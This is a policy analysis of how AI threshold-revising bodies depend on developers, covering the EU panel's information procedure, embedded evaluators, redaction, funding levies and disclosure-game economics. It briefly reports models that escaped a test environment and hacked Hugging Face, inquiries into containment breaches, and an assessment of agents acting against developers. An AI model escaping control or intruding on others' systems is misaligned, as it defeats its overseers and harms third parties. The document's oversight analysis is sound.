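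An expert panel is cheaper and quicker to set up than a permanent technical staff, but its value depends on its members. The EU's earlier High-Level Expert Group on AI had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". The current Scientific Panel excludes developers' employees, which protects its independence but also means that no member works on a developer's newest models. Permanent staff at the AI Office could partly make up for this if they had enough computing power to train and test their own models. Without it, even very good engineers would mostly review other people's results.

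### Data on training runs and test results

Developers have commercial reasons to keep training data private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish.

European law partly solves this problem. A developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission learns about models above the threshold without having to ask. A developer whose model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP has no such duty, yet a decision to lower the threshold would turn on models like that one. To learn about them, the Scientific Panel has to go through the procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

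1. The Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints one member as rapporteur for a task, with two others as contributors.
2. The rapporteur drafts a request. It must explain why the task can't go ahead without the information, and why a smaller or less detailed set of documents wouldn't be enough.
3. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, authorizes the request.
4. The AI Office judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks from the date of a complete request, but it can stop the clock by asking for more detail.
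5. If the office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then sends the request to the developer.
6. Before seeing the answer, the rapporteur promises to use it only for the stated purpose and describes how the group will keep it confidential. The office can still withhold the documents if it foresees a security risk.
7. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the documents, for a limited time that the office can extend.

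Drafting the request may be harder than winning the vote. A rapporteur might suspect that models just below the threshold now match last year's models above it. Proving this would require compute figures and test results for perhaps a dozen models from six companies, and the rapporteur would have to specify the documents without knowing what each company records. A narrow request could miss the important test, while a broad one risks being refused as disproportionate.

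An alert about a model needs 31 votes on a full panel, but at most three of those voters can have read the developer's documents. At least 28 therefore have to rely on their colleagues' judgement without seeing the figures behind it. It is reasonable to keep the group of readers small, since panel members have other jobs and a leak would make developers resist later requests. But the AI Office could let any member who is about to vote read the documents in a secure room, which would add little risk.

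The procedure doesn't require developers' consent at any stage, so it makes the panel less dependent on companies but more dependent on the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's in-house science service also jointly run the panel's secretariat. This dependence is awkward if the panel wants data that might show the Commission has left the threshold unchanged for too long. The office must report requests and its decisions on them to the European AI Board, where member states sit, but the regulation doesn't require it to publish refusals.

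So far the panel's known involvement has come through the AI Office's inquiries. In the autumn of 2026 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about recent incidents in which models had escaped human control. The panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

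This is real influence for a panel whose members took office in June, but it is less than the power to question companies directly, because the AI Office decided which companies to question and on what subject. The Commission didn't announce whether panel members would see the answers. The questions also concerned incidents, whereas a threshold review would need compute figures and test scores from models that had caused no incidents. When the panel met again on 23 November, its members could propose topics for future work to discuss with the AI Office. A review of the 10^25 figure would be an obvious choice.

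A regular reporting duty would help more than a better request procedure. The EU could require developers to file a short yearly report on every model above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the current threshold, stating its training compute and its scores on a few standard tests. The panel could then see models approaching the threshold without having to justify a request. Developers would still produce the figures, and could choose which tests to report unless the law named them. Estimates based on chip numbers would catch large errors in reported compute but reveal little about test results.

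### Access to models and the right to publish

A body that wants to know what a model can do must test it or rely on someone who has, and testing only the finished model can miss a lot. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final version could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to benefit from that conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, an outside organization whose staff work inside a developer. The conclusion still seems right, because nobody can observe a training run by testing the finished model.

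In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). One proposal would have barred evaluators inside one company from working at another at the same time. That would seriously hamper anyone revising a threshold, who needs to compare models from several developers.

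Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic likens the team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. It gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

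A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
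|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
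| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | Information from employees needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What evaluators may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected conclusions, and any refusal to confirm what employees said | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected conclusions |

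Transluce acknowledges that it does not have access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint about the whole programme, pointing out that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

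The right to disclose restrictions is useful to a revising body. If Transluce publishes a list of the requests OpenAI declined, the body knows what evidence to demand under its own powers. The ban on results about internal models is harder to work around. Developers may use their most capable models internally for months before release, so a panel that relied on published assessments would not cover the most capable models in use.

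METR's study of Anthropic, finished in late October, is the best evidence so far of what redaction can do. METR staff reviewed internal test scores, training compute and staffing data, and held about 15 interviews. But they lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. These findings suggest that a compute threshold may go out of date faster than past trends imply.

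But a revising body would struggle to set a threshold from these findings. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the test scores. If the computation needed for a given ability used to halve every year, and the whole speed-up comes from better training methods, a 10^25 FLOP threshold would have to fall to about 10^24 after three years at the low end of the range to keep covering models of the same ability. At the high end, it would have to fall to about 2.4 × 10^22. These two thresholds would cover very different sets of companies.

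The evidence that might narrow the range is largely secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk and to outline what was missing. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

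Seeing the private evidence can change an assessment. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which a reader of the public version would have had less reason to suspect.

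Redaction isn't always so heavy. Earlier in 2026 METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, though two assessments are too few to be sure. Anthropic seems to guard evidence about the speed of its research more closely than evidence about misbehaving models, and a revising body most needs to know about the speed of research.

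All of these arrangements are voluntary, and the developer chooses the evaluator. Bank examiners, by contrast, work under a law that the bank can't renegotiate, and they report to a regulator. An AI law could copy this by requiring every assessment to be sent unredacted to the body that revises the threshold. Transluce will already give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so sending an agency a copy would take little extra work. In the EU, the Commission can instead appoint members of the Scientific Panel to evaluate models on its behalf. Those experts would work for the regulator from the start, though someone would still have to decide how much of their evidence the public could see.

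### Money

A body can depend on whoever pays it even when nobody attaches conditions. The EU panel takes no money from developers, but the Commission pays its members only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are unpaid. If a proper study of the threshold took 40 working days, the office could request it and the members doing it would be paid, but a member who started it without a request would have to give up two months of paid work.

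Outside evaluators have tried to avoid depending on developers by refusing payment. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn study, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. But Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and providing devices and office space. Anthropic lists financial and operational independence among the things evaluators need. Free computing compromises an evaluator's independence only slightly in a six-week study, but a body that used a developer's computers to review a threshold every year would have to stop if the developer withdrew them. An evaluator that refuses all such help must find donors, who may have views about where thresholds should be.

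The final version of New York's RAISE Act requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay "pro rata assessments", which are shares of the cost of the office that oversees them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law had such a levy. California's yearly threshold review therefore has to be funded from the state budget, in competition with everything else the state pays for.

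Suppose New York's office costs $12 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each paying $2 million, or at most 0.4% of its revenue. A developer that disliked the office's work couldn't stop paying. If one company's revenue fell below $500 million, the other five would pay $2.4 million each and the office's budget wouldn't change. If the six were voluntary donors instead, any one of them could cut the budget by a sixth by withdrawing, and the office's staff would know that. A compulsory levy therefore creates much less dependence than voluntary funding, provided that the companies have no say over its size.

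American drug regulation shows why that condition matters. Drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing new medicines at the Food and Drug Administration. Von Knebel links these fees to faster approvals but also to more drugs being withdrawn for safety reasons. This is a correlation, and the fees themselves may not be the cause. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency and the industry have negotiated performance goals that include review deadlines. Pressure to meet a deadline could lead to hasty approvals no matter who paid the reviewers' salaries. An AI levy that came with negotiated targets, such as a maximum time for deciding whether a model is above the threshold, might have the same effect.

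The formula for a levy can also give developers and the office's staff a stake in the threshold. If the total stays at $12 million and a lower threshold brings in six more developers, each company's share falls from $2 million to $1 million, so the original six gain a little from wider coverage. With a fixed fee of $2 million per developer, the office's income would double instead, which would give its staff a reason to favour a lower threshold. New York avoids the worst of this because its legislature controls the definitions, but a body that both set the threshold and kept the fees would have a conflict of interest. Its budget should come from a formula that doesn't depend on how many companies it covers.

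Funding the office from general taxation would avoid that conflict and remove its financial link to developers. But legislators can save money by cutting the office's budget, and developers can lobby them to do so. Cutting the budget of an office funded by a levy saves taxpayers nothing, so it is harder to justify. A levy seems the safer choice for a small technical office that oversees wealthy companies.

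### Which remedies remove dependence

| Remedy | Effect on dependence | Who could still stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent technical staff with their own computing power | Removes much of the need for developers to explain their figures | Whoever sets the agency's pay and budget |
| Staff on loan from developers | Fills a gap but leaves the dependence in place | The developer |
| Yearly reporting required by law | Removes the need to ask for basic figures, though developers still produce them | A developer willing to break the law |
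| The EU panel's requests for information | Moves dependence from developers to the Commission | The AI Office |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | Adds skilled observers but leaves developers in control of access | The developer |
| Evaluators appointed by the regulator, with legal access | Moves control of access to the regulator | The regulator, or a developer willing to pay the fine |
| Compulsory levy | Ends reliance on voluntary payments | The legislature |

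Only the agency's own staff and computers come close to removing dependence, and even they need developers' data. Legal powers mostly move dependence to a public authority, which is still worthwhile because a public authority has to answer to courts and voters. The EU panel is not fully independent, since it needs the Commission's agreement to see a document and a request from the AI Office to get paid.

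These remedies also depend on one another. An agency's engineers would be guessing if they had no right to see training records, and an agency that had the records but no engineers would probably ask the developers to explain them. A government with little money might begin with compulsory reporting and four or five people able to read the filings. That would cost far less than putting evaluators inside every company, and the staff could use the filings to identify the companies that most needed a visit.

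## How selective information can move a threshold

A panel can be honest, technically able and free of financial ties, and still put the threshold where a developer wants it, because the developer chooses what to tell the panel. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. According to Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most of their models assume either that an informed party can say anything and nobody can check it, or that the party can hide evidence but can't fake it. A developer's opinion about where a threshold belongs resembles the first case, and its test results resemble the second.

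### Advice that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) introduced the standard model of advice that can't be checked, often called "cheap talk". In the model, an expert who knows more than the decision-maker sends a message, and the decision-maker then chooses an action that affects them both. Each side understands the other's interests.

Their best-known example fits AI thresholds well. Suppose the right threshold is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Let 0 stand for 10^25 FLOP and 1 for 10^27, so each step of 0.5 multiplies the threshold by ten. The developer knows the right value and the panel doesn't. The panel's loss is the square of the distance between the threshold it sets and the right one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The developer's loss is the square of the distance between the threshold the panel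 sets and a point b above the right one. If b is 0.05, the developer wants a threshold about 26% above the right one, which is a fairly mild conflict of interest.

Even a small gap between the threshold a developer wants and the right one makes the developer's exact figures useless to the panel. Suppose the developer wants a threshold 0.05 above the right value, which it knows is 0.40. If the panel believed whatever it heard, the developer would report 0.45. If the panel expected this and subtracted 0.05, the developer would report 0.50, and so on. Vaguer messages can still be informative, because exaggerating would then change the threshold by a large amount. If the only choices are "low", "middle" and "high", a developer may prefer an honest "middle" to a "high" that would produce a threshold well above even the one it wants.

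The panel responds to each message with the midpoint of the range it covers. For the messages to be honest, a developer exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two resulting thresholds. This makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b. If a(i) is the i-th boundary counting up from zero, then

a(i) = i·a(1) + 2i(i − 1)b

The last boundary has to equal 1 and the first has to be above 0. The largest possible number of messages, N, is therefore the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. When b is 0.05, this is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three. Setting a(3) equal to 1 gives boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467.

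| Message | Range of the right threshold | Threshold the panel sets | In FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 | 10^25.13 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 | 10^25.60 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 | 10^26.47 |

At the first boundary, for example, the developer would prefer 0.183, which is midway between 0.067 and 0.300. The "high" message is the least informative because the developer has the most reason to exaggerate in that direction. A panel that hears "high" knows only that the right threshold lies in a range whose top is nearly 12 times its bottom, compared with less than twice for "low".

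Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist. They supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

The developer's interest makes the panel's thresholds less precise but doesn't bias them on average. The panel knows that the developer favours higher thresholds and allows for this by choosing the middle of each range. The result can be too high or too low, but over all possible cases the average threshold is 0.5, equal to the average of the right ones. Individual errors can still be large. If the right value is 0.48, or 10^25.96 FLOP, the panel sets a threshold more than three times too high.

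This imprecision hurts the developer too. Before learning the right value, it would benefit from committing to report honestly, but once it knows the value it has a reason to exaggerate. The panel would make smaller errors on average if it let the developer set the threshold. Every threshold would then be 0.05 too high, so the average squared error would be 0.0025, compared with 0.016 under the three messages. But this is a poor reason to hand over the decision, because every error would favour the developer and nobody outside the company can measure b.

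The result about averages also depends on the panel knowing b. Suppose the panel thinks that b is 0.05 when it is really 0.10. The developer now says "high" whenever the right value is above 0.417 and "middle" whenever it is between 0.083 and 0.417, but the panel still sets the thresholds in the table. The average threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.533, which is about 17% more FLOP. The panel can make this mistake without misunderstanding the technology or being dishonest, because the mistake is about how much a company gains from a higher threshold, a commercial question that machine-learning experts may be badly placed to answer.

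As b grows, fewer distinct messages remain credible, and from b = 0.25 upwards the developer's messages convey no information. At b = 0.25, the developer wants a threshold about 3.2 times the right one. The panel does best to ignore the developer and choose 0.5, or 10^26 FLOP. The same happens if a developer simply wants the highest threshold it can get, since it would send the most favourable message whatever it knew. The model is therefore most useful for developers who accept the law's purpose but give more weight to its costs, and a panel needs evidence when dealing with the others.

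### Evidence that a panel can check

In theory, checkable evidence can solve the problem even without a power to demand it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that could each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie about it, but may be vague. If the seller says "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits what they hear, the seller does best to state the exact number.

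Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News*. One of his examples is a regulated firm that chooses what data to show its regulator. The regulator adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the firm responds by disclosing everything.

Economists call the process "unravelling", because concealment ends first among those with the most favourable information, then among those below them. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so anyone above 2.9 would do better to reveal theirs too. The remaining silent students then average 2.45, and everyone above that reveals their grades as well. Eventually only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain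 by revealing it.

Grossman's argument requires evidence that is easy to communicate and check, and not all evidence about AI models is. A panel therefore can't solve the problem just by announcing that it will treat every missing test result as a bad one. A doctor can easily prove which medical school they attended, but would have to teach a patient a good deal of medicine to prove the value of their research on ulcers. A model's score on a public test is like the doctor's medical school, while a claim that the model would be safe in the hands of a determined attacker is more like the research.

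Milgrom's version also requires that the decision-maker can tell whenever information is withheld. For AI, this is the harder condition to meet, because the developer may be the only one who knows which tests it has run.

### When silence no longer gives bad news away

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news. A manager with bad news can then stay silent, because investors can't distinguish that manager from one who has nothing to report.

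Smith's version of Dye's model can quantify this. Suppose an AI model's danger score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the developer wants the panel to think it is low. The developer may not have run the test, and if it didn't, it has no way to prove that. In equilibrium, the developer reveals scores below a cut-off and hides scores above it. The cut-off equals the panel's best estimate of the score when the developer reports nothing.

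| Chance that the developer never ran the test | Developers hide scores above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91 |
| 10% | 76 |
| 50% | 59 |

If the panel thinks there is a 1% chance that a model was never tested, developers can hide the worst 9% of results. If the chance is 50%, the panel treats a model with a hidden score of 95 as though it had scored 59. It treats untested models the same way, although their true average is 50, so developers with nothing to hide have their models judged worse than they are on average. A panel that reasons correctly is still right on average, but it can't tell which silent developers to worry about.

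Partial evidence can be more dangerous than no evidence, because a panel can mistake it for complete evidence. Suppose a developer has ten danger scores for models near the threshold, 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, with a mean of 55. If the developer shows the panel only the three lowest, the panel sees a mean of 20. A panel whose policy is to raise the threshold when the mean is below 30 would then raise it. Because all three scores are genuine, outside laboratories could repeat the tests and get the same results without discovering that the other seven were left out.

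A panel that knew there were ten results could respond as Grossman's buyers do and assume that each of the seven missing scores was 100, which gives a mean of 76. That mean is worse for the developer than the true one, so the developer would publish all ten results. A panel that doesn't know the number can't do this fairly, because another developer may have run only three tests and be showing all of them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds this pattern across earlier models, where unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and its holder can't prove that there is no more.

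The most useful question for a panel is how many tests a developer ran. Getting a list of planned tests before the developer knows the results is even better, because a legal power to demand documents works best when the panel knows which ones to ask for. The developer could still avoid running tests it expected to go badly, unless a set of tests were required.

Developers can steer even a panel that knows the test exists if the panel has only a few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies such decision-makers, including a policymaker who must pick from a short list. Suppose a panel can either leave the threshold at 10^25 FLOP or raise it to 10^26, and it wants to raise it only if the expected danger score is below 30. Scores are again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so a fully informed panel would raise the threshold 30% of the time. But if every developer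 with a score below 58 says only "our score is below 58", the panel's expected score for them is 29, so it raises the threshold 58% of the time.

A developer with a score of 10 could break up this arrangement by proving its score, but has no reason to, because the threshold is going up anyway. The panel would have done better to announce in advance that it would assume the worst score in any range. Then only developers who could prove that they scored below 30 would have got the increase. Moving thresholds in smaller steps would also help, because a developer with a very low score could get a larger increase by proving it.

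The kind of bad news a developer withholds depends on what it wants. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, studied company managers whose investors don't know what the managers know, and found that full disclosure is never an equilibrium. Managers who care only about a high share price reveal moderately bad news and hide the worst. Managers whose interests are roughly in line with investors' reveal very bad news and hide the moderate kind. If developers are like the second group, a panel would probably hear about a model that could cause a catastrophe, but not about a steady rise in what models just below the threshold can do, even though it would need evidence of that rise to revise the threshold in time.

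Hummel and colleagues also show that full disclosure can break down when there is no limit to how bad the truth might be, even if everyone knows that the expert is informed. A sceptical panel then has no worst case to assume when the expert stays silent. A panel that wants to draw conclusions from silence should therefore ask for results on a fixed scale, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, because a question like "how much damage could this model do?" has no obvious worst answer.

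Disclosure can also harm a developer for reasons unrelated to danger. In a model that Smith presents, an informed company stays silent if it would lose more than it gained by disclosing. If danger scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and disclosure harms a developer as much as ten extra points would, developers hide every score above 80. The harm might come from revealing a trade secret, which is why companies redact some contracts before filing them with American securities regulators. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on the company's research speed are hard for a panel to interpret in the same way, because evidence that would help competitors may also be evidence that a threshold is out of date.

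Developers can also choose when to release evidence. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) studies a case in which the facts change over time and the holder of evidence decides when to release it. If the evidence is dated, the holder releases bad evidence only once it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the present. A developer might wait until a newer model has replaced last year's before admitting that the old one did badly on a test. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a panel that gets such evidence a year late could set the threshold twice as high as it should be.

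Removing the dates wouldn't solve this, because developers would then sometimes withhold good evidence too. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) has a related result on evidence whose age only its holder knows. If certifying the age costs anything, holders of fresh evidence may pay to certify it, but holders of old enough evidence stay silent. A panel should therefore suspect that an undated score is old, and set its own deadlines for results instead of waiting for developers to volunteer them.

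### Asking a second expert

A panel that distrusts one developer could ask another. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the cheap-talk model to a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. The decision-maker can't learn everything the experts know from two rounds of advice, but may do so from an extended debate in which they can rebut each other.

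When two developers both want a higher threshold, the second has little reason to correct the first's exaggeration, so the panel learns very little from their agreement. Statements from five developers may be no more informative than one from the developer with the least to gain from a higher threshold. An expert who wants a lower threshold will challenge a developer's figure if it is too high, and the developer will do the same if the expert's is too low. Committees that balance industry seats with consumer or safety seats rely on the same idea, but the experts' interests have to be opposed, whatever their job titles.

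The same approach can work with checkable evidence. Suppose a safety laboratory has the same ten danger scores as the developer and shows the panel the three highest (80, 90 and 100). The mean of these and the developer's 10, 20 and 30 is 55, which is also the mean of all ten scores. The match is exact only because the scores are evenly spaced, but even without an exact match, the panel would at least know that high scores exist.

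The main obstacle to applying Krishna and Morgan's model here is that both of its experts know the truth. A safety group that has never seen the developer's results can say they are probably incomplete, but the developer can say the same about any criticism. Giving an opponent a seat on the panel but no access to the data therefore provides much less protection than the theory implies. It could even do harm if the panel takes the midpoint between the positions of a developer who knows the answer and a critic who is guessing.

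### Reputation, repeated dealings and penalties

These models mostly describe a single encounter. Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to make the case for concealment as strong as possible. But developers will meet the same regulators every year. If a company is caught hiding seven results out of ten, regulators might not believe its next submission. Volunteering a bad result might earn it some trust for later.

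Such considerations seem to affect what companies disclose. Smith notes that managers often release bad news, more often than voluntary-disclosure models can explain. These models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, but managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit for keeping quiet. The figures of 91, 76 and 59 therefore probably exaggerate how much an established developer would hide in a routine yearly review.

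Concern for its reputation is less likely to keep a developer honest when one decision matters far more than the rest. Suppose that a higher threshold would save a developer $200 million and that lost credibility would cost it $10 million a year for five years. Hiding unfavourable results would be profitable even if discovery were certain. A developer might also report candidly for several years on questions where it had little at stake, then exploit the panel's trust when a large change to the threshold was under review. The panel could hardly distinguish this strategy from real candour.

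Penalties for lying also have limits. They discourage false statements, which makes a developer's claims closer to checkable evidence than to claims that carry no consequences if false. But the developer who showed three results out of ten did not lie. A penalty would apply only if the law required a complete list of tests and treated an omission as a false statement.

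## Thresholds left unrevised and powers to revise cut back

A developer that prefers the current threshold does not need to mislead the revising body if that body never considers changing it. As the technology changes, an unrevised threshold covers different models each year, which benefits some companies more than others. Influence by inaction means that an interested party succeeds in keeping a threshold the same while its effect changes.

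Companies and governments can try to influence whether and when a revision happens, or who has the power to make it. In the European Union, the dispute since 2025 has been over whether and when to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In California, it was over who could change the definitions in SB 53.

### How a fixed number changes its effect

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute behind the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, five times the Act's threshold. Google announced that model in December 2023, the same month EU negotiators agreed on the Act. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 46 times the threshold. The threshold once covered only the few largest models, but it now also covers many that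 are far behind the leaders.

An unrevised threshold can be too low and too high at once. It covers older models that are no longer remarkable and, because training methods have improved, misses newer ones that would have worried the people who set it.

The thresholds also leave out inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold laws and found that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each answer, without bringing it any closer to the threshold. Raising or lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the law would still count only training compute.

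### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

In July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had reported training it with more than 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders estimated that a few others, including GPT-4, had also crossed that threshold. By April 2025, about 30 models had crossed it, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that might be. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

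| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1 reported, a few more estimated | | *Training Compute Thresholds* |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Mid-2025 | 33, with 22 more possible | 2 of the 25 that have a numerical estimate | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 (projected) | | About 30 notable models | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 (projected) | 165 (range 103 to 306) | 81 (range 45 to 148) | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |

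If the number of models above 10^25 grows steadily from the April 2025 count to the middle forecast for 2028, it would be about 65 in December 2026. The true figure could be far from that. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that shares its title with the 2024 paper, gives projections for dates up to August 2026 that range from 25 models to 2,007. The law may not apply to every model in these counts, and Epoch AI leaves out fine-tuned versions of models it has already counted.

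Much of the uncertainty arises because developers don't disclose details of their training. Only nine of the 33 estimates on Epoch AI's list are high-precision, and ten are speculative. In its wider database, Epoch AI calls an estimate "confident" if it should be right within a factor of three, and "speculative" if it could be off by a factor of 30. The general growth is clear, but nobody outside the companies and the Commission could identify exactly which models a small change in the threshold would affect.

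### Who gains from a higher threshold and who from delay

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 would have freed eight of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list from the presumption of systemic risk, at least until they trained a model above the new threshold. None of the eight, which included Meta, NVIDIA, ByteDance and France's Mistral, had a model that seemed likely to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

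The relief would be worth most to small companies. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher amount is the limit. For a company with €100 million in turnover, 3% would be only €3 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

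The largest developers have less to gain from an increase, because their newest models would stay above 10^26 anyway. They might prefer the present threshold, which imposes the same duties on smaller rivals and spreads the regulator's attention over more models. The AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit could manage at most 18 Apollo-sized projects a year, so examining 65 models would take more than three and a half years. There is no public evidence that any large developer has lobbied to keep the threshold at 10^25 for these reasons.

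Developers of efficient models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP benefit most clearly from delay. Their models would be covered only if the Commission designated them individually or the threshold were lowered, and the governments known to have pressed for a change wanted it raised.

### The European threshold since 2025

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), ran a pool of outside experts in close collaboration with the AI Office. One resulting study, by Erben and colleagues, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The experts thought a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended reviews twice a year, though elsewhere in the study they lean towards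 continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

Erben and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence. Few developers publish details of their training, so the experts relied partly on informal conversations with AI company employees. This is a form of expertise dependence, and the study's main recommendation would relieve most developers of duties. But the argument that regulators can examine only a limited number of models doesn't rest on anything a developer told them, and anyone can check it against the public counts of models. Those counts also suggest that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would soon have been too low for their purpose, since Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027.

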